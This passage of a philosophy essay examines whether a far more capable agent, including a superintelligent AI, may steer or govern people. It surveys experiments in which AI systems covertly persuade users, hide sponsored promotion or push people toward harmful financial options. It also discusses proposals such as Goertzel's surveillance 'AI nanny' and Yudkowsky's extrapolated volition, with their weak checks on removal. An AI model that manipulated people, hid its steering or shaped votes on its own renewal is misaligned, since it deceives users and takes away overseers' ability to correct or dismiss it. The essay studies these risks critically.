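He also accepts that his objection may fail in the limiting case, where Nora knows that an authority is infallible about her interests and always sincere. She might then be justified in letting its directives replace her judgement, however competent she was. If the authority were right 99% of the time, she would be right in only about 8% of their disagreements, even about her family, so giving its view the weight it deserves would be almost the same as obeying it.

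### Whether an infallible agent may punish

Himma's objection to enforcement does not weaken as the agent improves. He imagines an agent that is never wrong about what morality requires and orders only that. Everyone ought to do what it orders because the acts are right, and the order adds nothing to the duty they already had. A thief who disobeys its order not to steal wrongs the victim but not the agent.

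Himma concludes that infallibility alone does not give the agent a right to punish the thief. He compares the case to that of a child who steals from a neighbour. The child has wronged the neighbour, but the parents normally have the right to punish the child, because the child owes them obedience. An agent that claims a similar right must show that people owe it obedience, and its record of being correct is not enough to show this.

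Defenders of Raz can reply that some directives do create new duties. Nobody has a duty to drive on the right until an authority picks a side. Himma answers that driving on the left then becomes wrong because it endangers people who expect others to keep right, not because it is disobedient. His answer is less convincing for taxes, since nobody owes any particular amount until somebody sets it. But settling such matters requires a body whose decisions people already follow, such as an ordinary parliament, and rarely requires superior knowledge.

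Himma's main example compares two countries. The officials of Coercia are always right about what the law should require. They also despise the citizens as an inferior race, never listen to them, and would lose power at once if the citizens could remove them. In Consentia, elected officials are no wiser than anyone else, but they consult the people and have their support. The normal justification thesis, taken as sufficient for legitimacy, implies that Coercia's government is legitimate and leaves open whether Consentia's is. Himma thinks Consentia's government is the legitimate one.

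The Coercia example is less decisive than it looks, because much of what is wrong with Coercia is its officials' contempt. An infallible ruler that respected its subjects and heard their complaints would be harder to condemn. But Himma has shown that respect and a hearing for complaints matter to legitimacy in addition to being right. He also notes that the thesis sets no limit on penalties. Because it requires only that directives be sound, a ruler could satisfy it and still hang people for parking beside a fire hydrant.

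The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two cases. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose clients would do better by following the adviser's instructions than by choosing for themselves. They would be unwise to ignore the instructions, but they are not accountable to the adviser for doing so. In the other case, which Thomas Christiano adapts from Bernard Williams, George hates the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because anyone else would run it better. He slows the war effort most by keeping the job and following orders. So he best acts on his own reasons by obeying the Nazis, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him.

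Raz answers Darwall by separating the power to create a duty from a right to be owed obedience, and says that his thesis concerns only the power. He can also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional, because clients need not try to get rich. George's case is more troublesome. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions for authority. Nathan Adams, for example, holds that an authority must be trustworthy and must accept responsibility for its power over other people's duties. Even the agent with the best judgment might meet neither condition.

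### Recognising the expert

In all these examples, the subjects know who the authority is and what it wants. Viehoff argues that getting this knowledge is usually the difficult part in politics. An expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it is worth having only if those people are more reliable at finding and following the expert than at deciding for themselves. He calls this the identifiability condition.

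Suppose Nora has to pick the authority out of a crowd of people who claim to be experts. The real one is right 80% of the time and the frauds are right 30% of the time. If she picks the real one with probability *q*, she will be right with probability 0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*).

| Chance that Nora picks the real expert | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50 |
| 60% | 60 |
| 90% | 75 |

Nora is right 60% of the time when she decides for herself. If she is no better at picking experts than at making the decisions, she gains nothing by obeying one. Misunderstanding what the expert tells her would likewise reduce how often she is right.

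People can often recognize expertise they lack. Someone who could never make a pair of shoes can tell whether they fit, and can judge a doctor by whether patients recover. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different. To check whether someone else has judged moral questions well in the past, a person must compare their answers with her own considered view, so she has to use the ability she hopes to replace. Still, if she often disagrees with a friend at first but comes to agree after thinking it over, she has reason to trust the friend when there is no time to think.

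A ruler also needs authority over most of a country, so most citizens must be able to recognise the same person as an expert. Viehoff calls this the convergence condition. People whose considered moral views differ will reliably pick out different experts. They might agree that someone is unbiased and thoughtful, but many people are, and this does not single out one of them to rule.

People can benefit from an expert without knowing that they are following one. A small child obeys its parents because they are its parents, and still gains from their knowledge. A society might have a custom of obeying the oldest judge, who happened to be wise. Viehoff doubts that the benefit would last. Power brings rewards, so people would seek the post without acquiring the wisdom, and citizens who did not know why the custom was useful could not tell when it had stopped being so. Nobody else would be likely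 to correct the problem, whereas a child eventually learns to stop obeying, and the state can step in if parents are unfit.

Kirby finds Raz undecided about whether subjects must recognise an authority for it to bind them. In 2006 Raz wrote that an authority must be knowable to its subjects. This requirement supports his claim that people who obey still rely on themselves, because their own judgement led them to accept the authority. It also gives him a reply to the anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, who argued that nobody may give up the duty to decide for themselves. But in other writings Raz lets a government act on true beliefs about the good that some citizens reject. Kirby thinks Raz must choose. If recognition is necessary, an abler agent has no authority over people who can't reliably tell that it meets Raz's conditions. If it isn't, the agent may bind them anyway, but nobody can then claim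 that those people are still following their own judgement.

### When nobody doubts who knows best

Viehoff acknowledges that his argument depends on facts about politics in societies where people hold different moral views. He doesn't claim that expertise could never justify authority. If one agent's superiority were obvious to everyone, both of his conditions might be met, in which case this objection to its rule would no longer apply.

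Doubt about an agent's competence would disappear first for technical matters, because anyone can check whether its bridges stand up and its forecasts come true. Viehoff allows that a government's chief scientist might have authority over how to limit an epidemic, once citizens have democratically accepted a duty to limit it. An agent whose competence nobody doubted could have this sort of authority over much of what governments do, from flood defences to the dosage of vaccines.

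Moral superiority would be harder to establish in the same way. Each citizen would have to conclude, on reflection, that the agent's moral judgements were better than their own. If their considered views differ, a single set of judgements can't match all of them. The agent could tell different people different things, but it could not then govern them under one law. It could also persuade them all to agree, but their agreement would be good evidence of its expertise only if it had persuaded them by showing them something true. A sufficiently persuasive agent might have won their agreement whether or not what it showed them was true, and it is unclear whether people could tell the difference.

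Even if knowing better gives no right to rule, citizens who accepted that the agent knew best could still give it an office. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because of their expertise from the claim that experts should fill posts whose authority has some other source. A judge's rulings bind because of the courts' place in the legal system, and would bind just as much if a less able judge had made them. Voters may consider expertise when filling such a post, and if they choose well, everyone benefits, including people who could not have identified the better candidate.

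Viehoff doesn't think expertise entitles anyone to a post, since an expert who deserves recognition could receive a prize instead. He also warns constitution writers against fixing for decades which abilities an official must have, because a country's problems change. Where an office has authority partly because people chose its holder as equals, he suggests that protecting this equality should generally come before getting more reliable decisions. That is a reason to give even an undoubted expert a fixed term, which voters could decline to renew.

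## From steering choices to governing people

An agent that holds an office gives orders, and people can ask what entitles it to give them. A far more capable agent might not need to give any. It could advise people, set their defaults and choose what they see first, while leaving them free to ignore all of it. If an employer may do this with a pension plan, perhaps such an agent may do it with everything else:

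1. Steering that leaves people's options open does not violate their autonomy.
2. A far more capable agent can steer people so that they do better by their own lights.
3. It is permissible to benefit people in ways that do not violate their autonomy.
4. So such an agent may govern people by steering them.

This argument is a reconstruction. Thaler and Sunstein defend something close to (1) for ordinary nudges, but they do not argue for rule by a superior agent. Sunstein also accepts that a manipulative nudge can undermine autonomy even when people can refuse it. Someone who approves of automatic enrolment may still find it hard to say which premise to reject.

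One difficulty is that "autonomy" has to mean the same thing in (1) and (3). If violating autonomy just means taking options away, (1) is true almost by definition, but (3) is doubtful. Sabina took no options away from Ernest when she secretly paid his debt, yet Groll and Koepke think she wronged him. If violating autonomy also includes ignoring a person's right to decide how others treat them, (3) becomes plausible but (1) doubtful, because people can steer someone without asking. A defender could reply that this wrong is trivial when the steering is open and only concerns where a cafeteria puts its fruit. That is fair, but the reply becomes less convincing as the steering covers more of life and succeeds more often.

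### What an open option protects

Suppose a person makes 20 important choices, and each independently matches what the steerer wants with probability *p*. The probability that all 20 match is *p*²⁰.

| Chance that one choice goes the steerer's way | Chance that all 20 do | Average number that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 10 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

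The person has the same 20 chances to refuse in every row. A steerer may not need to get its way all 20 times. With a 90% chance of success each time, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least 15 times.

These figures do not yet show that anyone has lost control. A driver follows nearly every instruction from a navigation device because it is taking her where she wants to go. If it started sending her to the wrong city, she would notice and switch it off. How much a person's freedom to refuse protects her depends on what she would have done if the agent steering her had preferred something else. If 99 in 100 of her choices would follow the agent's preference whatever it was, she can still refuse, but that freedom no longer protects her from the agent's mistakes or bad intentions.

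### Hypernudges

Sunstein's choice engines would tailor their advice to each person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung had already named this kind of steering in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016). She defines a "hypernudge" as a nudge that a computer system personalises and keeps updating as it collects data. She contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks the driver and the traffic, and works out new directions if the driver ignores a turning. Such a system adjusts to what one person does and to trends across the whole population, sends data back to its designers for other uses, and can reach millions of people at once.

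Yeung classes hypernudging as a form of regulation. Regulators gather information, set a standard and change people's behaviour to meet it, and hypernudging involves doing all three continuously. This makes it closer to governing than a cafeteria display is. Yeung was writing about companies that steer people for profit. A benevolent agent would have better aims but could use the same techniques.

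Koralus, who wants AI to question people as Socrates did, adds that personalised steering is hard for the public to criticise. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour does not, they have no shared experience to argue about. He thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as cookie consent banners. He fears that at this scale soft paternalism could become "soft totalitarianism". That is a strong phrase for a system that punishes nobody, but his point about accountability is sound, because a government would find it hard to meet Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle if everybody got a different nudge.

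### How far AI can move people

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how strong this steering might be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations, averaging nine minutes, between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. It estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to use plenty of facts made a large difference, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

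A smaller experiment had seemed to show that tailoring mattered more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The researchers first reported that it also did better with these facts than without them, but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. So it is uncertain whether tailoring makes AI much more persuasive. Neither experiment tested Yeung's main concern, a system that learns from a person's behaviour over a long period and controls what that person sees.

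AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters and professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

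Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

A defender of (1) might welcome this result, since people who change their minds because of facts are responding to reasons, as Mill wanted. But the people in these conversations could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no connection with whether they felt their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive versions of the AI made inaccurate claims 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% on average. A person who is free to disagree but can't check the facts has to rely on the steerer's honesty.

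Steering can also work without changing what people think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. That is closer to reminding Luke to take his pills than to changing anyone's mind. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so these results are weak evidence about whether an AI could get people to change their diet or their job.

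All these participants had agreed to talk to a persuader and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

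The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. Users who were likely to encounter it more often did not change their minds more. However, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material.

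So hidden persuasion on a topic that seldom arises seems weak, and there was no sign that it builds up over time. But people will bring their decisions to an adviser that steers their lives, and each decision will give it a chance to persuade them. Shopping with an AI is a better comparison. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose any e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often participants picked a sponsored book, along with their average detection score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

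| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

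Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, this experiment suggests that people would often have bought something different if the steerer had preferred something different. If the rate of 61.2% held over 20 such purchases, about 12 would be of sponsored books, compared with four or five under ordinary search. This rate is far below 99%, and a book matters less to most people than a marriage or a medical treatment. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a trial with 233 people that involved more serious choices. Of those who discussed a financial decision with a manipulative AI, 62.3% shifted towards a harmful option, while 35.8% of a comparison group did.

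Premise (1) may therefore be true of a weak steerer but false of a strong one using the same methods. No experiment has measured how people respond to an agent far more capable than they are. But evidence on present systems shows that a steerer can keep most of its influence even when people keep their options and a label tells them who is steering.

### Satisfied customers

The book experiment also raises a problem for (2). After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it across the groups, with no significant difference, so readers who had listened to a persuasive AI valued their choice about as much as those who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasive AI groups.

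This may mean that nobody lost anything. A large catalogue contains many books that a reader would enjoy, and the AI could pick the sponsored one that suited them best. But if people are equally content with whatever the steerer leads them to choose, their contentment can't show that the choice was good. Sugden made this objection about Thomas and his operation, and it becomes more serious as the steerer becomes more persuasive. Premise (2) is safest for people like Ted, who had decided to give up smoking before anybody steered him.

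Premise (2) also states only that the agent *can* make people better off. A defender needs to add that it will.

### What steering leaves undone

Even if all three premises are true, they support only the claim that the agent may steer people for their own good. Governing also includes several tasks that people cannot be allowed to opt out of.

One is settling conflicts. Suppose 100 farms share a river that supplies 8,000 units of water a season, and each farm would like 100. The agent recommends 80. Ninety-nine farmers agree, but the one furthest upstream wants to flood his fields for rice and takes 1,000, which leaves the others with about 71 each. If the agent leaves him free to do this, his neighbours get less water. If it shuts his sluice gate, it is using force, which (1) does not permit. Nor does (3) justify the force, because the agent isn't acting for his good.

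The same difficulty is more obvious when governments try to prevent harm, since a law against arson would be useless if arsonists could opt out. Governments must also decide which options exist, such as whether farmers can own water, sell it to a city or leave it to their children. No farmer can opt out of these rules, because a right to water is worth having only if the neighbours must respect it. The employer's opt-out form depends on binding rules too. If a worker ticks "no" and still loses part of her pay, she needs a court that can order the employer to return it.

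Persuasion could replace force only if refusal were almost unknown. A defender might reply that an agent with enough skill could achieve this, for example by talking to the rice farmer until he agreed to take 80. But if it persuaded 99.99% of people on every question, a country of ten million would still have 1,000 who refused each time, and a few arsonists can burn down a town. If the agent could make refusal rarer than that for whatever arrangement it preferred, the freedom to refuse would no longer protect anybody.

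An agent that could win everyone's agreement only to fair arrangements would escape this objection. But then everyone would have to be able to recognise fairness once they heard the right reasons, and moral disagreements have often survived a great deal of argument. A more modest plan would leave courts, police and property law to an elected government and let the agent steer people only in their private affairs. That might be acceptable, but the agent would then be an adviser rather than a government.

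### Refusing a nudge and leaving a governor

A worker who opts out of the pension plan still faces her employer's other nudges, such as the default health insurance and the arrangement of food in the canteen. To escape them all, she has to change jobs. If one agent steers her whole society, even changing jobs may not free her from its influence.

Even if every nudge met the conditions for a real exit, a person could still be unable to leave the arrangement that produces the nudges. If she refuses one suggestion, a hypernudge is updated using her refusal and presents another, as Google Maps does when a driver misses a turning. If she ignores every suggestion, the choices of people who follow them still affect her, because shops stock what her neighbours buy and the politicians her neighbours elect make her laws.

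The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't freely choose to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can escape its master only by jumping into the sea.

The agent can also influence a person's decision to leave. Koralus argues that people partly discover their values by making choices, so an AI that takes part in most of their choices may shape the standards by which they judge it and decide whether to keep using it. Present chatbots don't seem to have this much influence. In the eight-week experiment, users whose chatbot secretly argued with them were slightly more likely than others to think it was biased. They were also less willing to keep using it, though they had other chatbots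 to go back to.

### Consent in advance

A defender could repair the argument by adding conditions. One is that people agree to the steering beforehand. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract. While they are well, they authorise doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The betting firm's panic button works the same way.

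A person's advance request to be steered answers the objection about authority, because the steerer is then following that person's instructions. On Dworkin's definition, this is no longer paternalism. Such a request can also permit more than steering, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast.

The appeal to Ulysses assumes that the earlier decision deserves more respect than the later one. That is plausible when a known danger separates the two, as the Sirens do, but much less so when someone signs at 20 and has simply changed her mind at 40. Ulysses also knew what he was agreeing to, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the island, whereas a general permission to steer a person towards whatever is good for her has no set end.

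Consent to hypernudging is hard to give. Yeung allows that a sign at a cafeteria door explaining why the healthy food comes first might make the arrangement acceptable, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. She doubts that online notices do the same. One study she cites estimated that reading every privacy policy a person meets would take 244 hours a year. Companies also collect data before they know all the ways they will use it. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread, and defended itself by pointing to the terms of service those users had accepted. Yeung adds that deceiving users would require their specific consent, beyond their agreement to share data.

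A far more capable agent would make this worse by inventing techniques that people could not have imagined when they signed the contract. If it was already steering them at that point, it may also have shaped their consent. However good the contract is, it binds only the person who made it, so the rice farmer can promise to take 80 units, but his neighbours can't promise that for him.

### Competing steerers

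People could instead choose among several agents and switch whenever they liked. Someone who suspected her agent of favouring one insurer could ask another agent the same question. Competition would make mistakes easier to spot and give each agent a reason to avoid annoying people. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company secretly trying to persuade users could drive some of them away, and that arguing harder would make the attempt easier to detect.

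This assumes that people can tell good steering from bad. In the book experiment, when the AI tried to persuade people without a label, fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues also found that people who had used a chat were more satisfied than people who had used ordinary search. Competition might therefore reward agents for being pleasant, since customers who can't judge the advice can still tell whether they enjoyed the conversation.

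The rivals also have to be independent. If a dozen advisers run on one company's model, a customer who switches between them is still under that company's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power, since they can decide which positions it will argue for.

Competition works better for advice than for government. Two farmers who share a river can use different advisers, but they must follow a single allocation of its water. If their advisers disagree, a higher authority must decide the allocation, and that authority will be governing the farmers.

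### Mandates that people can revoke

A country could give the agent power for a fixed term and let voters take it back. Unlike an individual opt-out, this arrangement would let the agent allocate the river and close the rice farmer's sluice gate, because it would hold an office that the citizens had created. The farmer might vote against the agent and still have to obey it. Its authority over him would then rest on whatever makes majority decisions binding, such as the fairness that Estlund and Viehoff discuss, and not on the claim that steering is harmless.

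The repair works only if the vote is a real check. An agent that talks to every citizen each day could easily influence an election on its own future. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation shifted a hypothetical ballot by 21 points. The law could forbid the agent to discuss its renewal and require it to stop giving political advice for some months before the vote. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers asked again five to ten months later, so a long silence might undo most of the effect of a single conversation, but it would do less about habits and loyalties formed over 20 years.

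Voters also need to be able to manage without the agent. If people no longer know how to run the reservoirs, some could die if the agent is dismissed, so voters might renew its mandate even if they thought badly of it. To prevent this, they would have to keep training engineers they hoped not to need. Some institution outside the agent's control must also be able to remove it if it loses the vote.

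### Limits on subject matter

The last repair is to restrict what the agent may steer. The agent might advise on vaccines, traffic and pension fees but stay out of religion, elections and the question of its own powers. If it steers five of a person's 20 important choices, she still makes the other 15 herself, even if it gets its way in all five. She therefore keeps some practice in judging, which she will need to judge the agent. Raz's worry that people might hand over too many decisions is another reason for this restriction.

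A limit of this kind works only if subjects stay separate, and they often overlap. Advice about diet can touch on religion, and advice about a career can determine where someone lives and whom she meets. In the eight-week experiment, universal basic income came up through questions about jobs and money. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could catch a chatbot bringing in a subject this way by sending it the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. That check is harder to apply to an agent that gives each person different advice for reasons only it understands. Auditors would need access to the agent's instructions and records, and the power to decide when a conversation about rent had become political.

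## Proposals for superintelligent overseers

Several writers have proposed making a machine an overseer rather than just an adviser, with standing power to steer or restrict the choices of people less capable than itself. Most have in mind a superintelligence, an agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The mildest proposal would change only the rules people live under, and the most ambitious would let AI make nearly every important public decision.

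### Better rules and no managers

Courts often follow earlier rulings even when a later judge knows more, partly because people can't plan or sign contracts unless they can predict how courts will rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, builds on this idea in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He thinks a helper far more capable than people could harm them by helping so much that their choices no longer affect the results, or so dependably that they stop making an effort, like some children with large trust funds.

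In his example, an AI aims to ensure that a man has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 if left to himself, so it gives him $250. He earned 99.975% of the money, but the AI would have covered any shortfall it foresaw, so he would have ended up with $1,000,000 even if he had been going to do nothing. A different AI might give him $1,000,000 whatever he was going to do.

| | He works | He does nothing | Difference his work makes |
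|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up the shortfall it foresees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times larger, but with it the man's income still depends on his own work. He loses control when help adjusts to cancel out his choices, as a hypernudge adjusts when someone ignores a suggestion.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to learn and use. Gravity, for example, has no exceptions, so people who want to fly study it and build wings instead of praying for help. The overseer would set the rules and then leave people to make their own decisions within them.

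Whether such rules are soft or hard paternalism depends on what they do. A rule that kept people from aging unless they wanted to would only give them another option, but a rule that kept drugs from harming their users would be hard in both senses, because it would take away the choice of someone who knowingly wanted to take the risk. Yudkowsky doesn't describe how people could repeal a rule they came to dislike, and the stability that makes rules useful also makes them difficult to change.

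A commenter on the essay raised the good objection that the improvements people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. Enforcing a rule against accidental death, for example, requires telling an accident from a stunt. That takes judgement, so people would again be living under a mind they could not predict.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes giving a machine more power, though for a limited time. He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that its advance will let smaller and less skilled groups do greater damage. Governments will find it increasingly hard to watch them all. He hopes people will eventually build AI far beyond human ability, but thinks nobody knows how to make it safe. He argues that a machine that exceeded people by about as much as people exceed apes would be easier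 to build and could keep the peace in the meantime.

The nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to:

- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
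- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals;
- leave its goals alone and not rapidly change its own intelligence;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The list does not include managing anyone's career, marriage or diet. Much of the nanny's work would not be paternalistic, since stopping someone from building a plague protects everybody else, which Mill's principle allows. The goal of abolishing only *involuntary* death is also consistent with Feinberg's distinction between voluntary and involuntary choices. But the nanny would be a hard paternalist by Sunstein's measure, because nobody could opt out of the surveillance or continue forbidden research by accepting a small penalty.

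The safeguard about majorities is weaker than it sounds. If 55% of people would object to something, that may not count as a strong majority, and the nanny could go ahead. The nanny itself would also predict what people would think.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. His machine would leave by handing power to a more intelligent AI, not to people. People could not dismiss it early either. If they learned to build safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait for the remaining 180, which Goertzel thinks they could spend pleasantly. He also imagines someone spotting a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake, and his only reply is "Oops." In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence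 forever.

He admits that the idea is odious, but he thinks that government is too and that the alternatives are worse. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give some support to this view in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They warn that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, and that containing it could require extreme and novel forms of surveillance and restraint. The responses they mention include favouring paths of development that leave some actor powerful enough to stabilise the world in an emergency, and improving existing international institutions.

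The weakest part of Goertzel's case is his claim that a nanny would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. The nanny's list of goals suggests they are right. To avoid whatever a strong majority would oppose, the machine must already understand what people value and keep acting on those values while it controls the world's robots.

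### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a machine that would find out what humanity wants before doing anything else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, even though he decided on box A. The machine would work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

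Three quantities would limit what it did:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is. If Fred's future wishes depend on choices he has not yet made, the machine should leave his options open.
- *Muddle* is how far the volition contradicts itself. Someone who would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one has a muddled wish.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but other conclusions might take years of education or remain incomprehensible to him.

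The machine would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. It would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it should not make them eat more. Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this while writing, and came to treat the rules about agreement as something humanity might choose later rather than as part of the original design.

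He wanted the machine's first output to be a decision about what should replace it, which might be a constitution, another AI or nothing at all. If humanity's volition was to live under the machine for a time, he thought the machine should set a few understandable background rules and not manage individual lives. He gave ageing as an example of a present rule he would like to change. He proposed a similar arrangement in 2009.

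The proposal looks like soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, since handing Fred box B corrects a mistake of fact. But Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary *enough*. Everyone chooses less well than they would if they were wiser and better, so almost any interference could count as soft if a machine used that ideal as its standard. The proposal may be hard paternalism by Sunstein's measure, because individuals would have no right to opt out. Yudkowsky once wanted to forbid even the smallest effect on people without their consent, but by 2004 he was no longer sure.

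Yudkowsky saw how dangerous this reasoning is when people use it on one another. He thinks a human friend should stop pressing Fred if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks a machine needs different precautions because it could extrapolate more reliably and would lack the human urge to meddle. He also denies that the machine's conclusions would have any moral authority, so people need not change their opinions to match them. He doesn't tell Fred that obeying makes him free, and to that extent he avoids the "real self" argument that Berlin criticized. But the machine would still act on the wishes of a hypothetical version of Fred.

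Before the machine's final launch, its programmers could refuse to start it. They could also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the machine but not adjust the outcome to their taste, because that would amount to taking over the world. Once running, the machine would shut down or replace itself if humanity's volition was against it. He expects that people would eventually grow wise enough to decide by direct vote.

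After the launch, however, the machine would judge whether to accept a protest. It would give some weight to an actual vote, but could override the vote if it predicted that the result would later horrify the voters.

Yudkowsky also accepts that most people's volitions might be selfish, so that 80% of humanity could vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights because, he says, if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. His modesty is reasonable, but it leaves a minority dependent on the goodwill of an imagined majority. Ordinary constitutions protect rights but let people amend them with difficulty, so a programmer who doubted his own list could still include it.

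### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wants the AIs to reflect on moral questions, change their minds when they find good arguments, and do what is best, rather than carry out humanity's present values or even a refined version of them.

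He gives three reasons to expect better decisions from them:

- Virtue. People have each virtue only to a limited degree. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas designers can aim at it directly, so an AI could in principle be as compassionate or honourable as they liked. Adelstein thinks current models are already kinder and more reflective than people. He suspects that he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough for the job.
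- Intelligence. A world with superintelligence will raise very hard practical questions, such as how to divide up the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop small groups from threatening whole civilisations.
- Speed. Some of these decisions may have to come faster than any human being can make them.

The arguments about intelligence and speed are hard to dispute if AI keeps improving, but the evidence for virtue is weaker. A model gives up nothing by answering kindly and thoughtfully, so its answers are poor evidence of how it would behave with power that nobody could take away.

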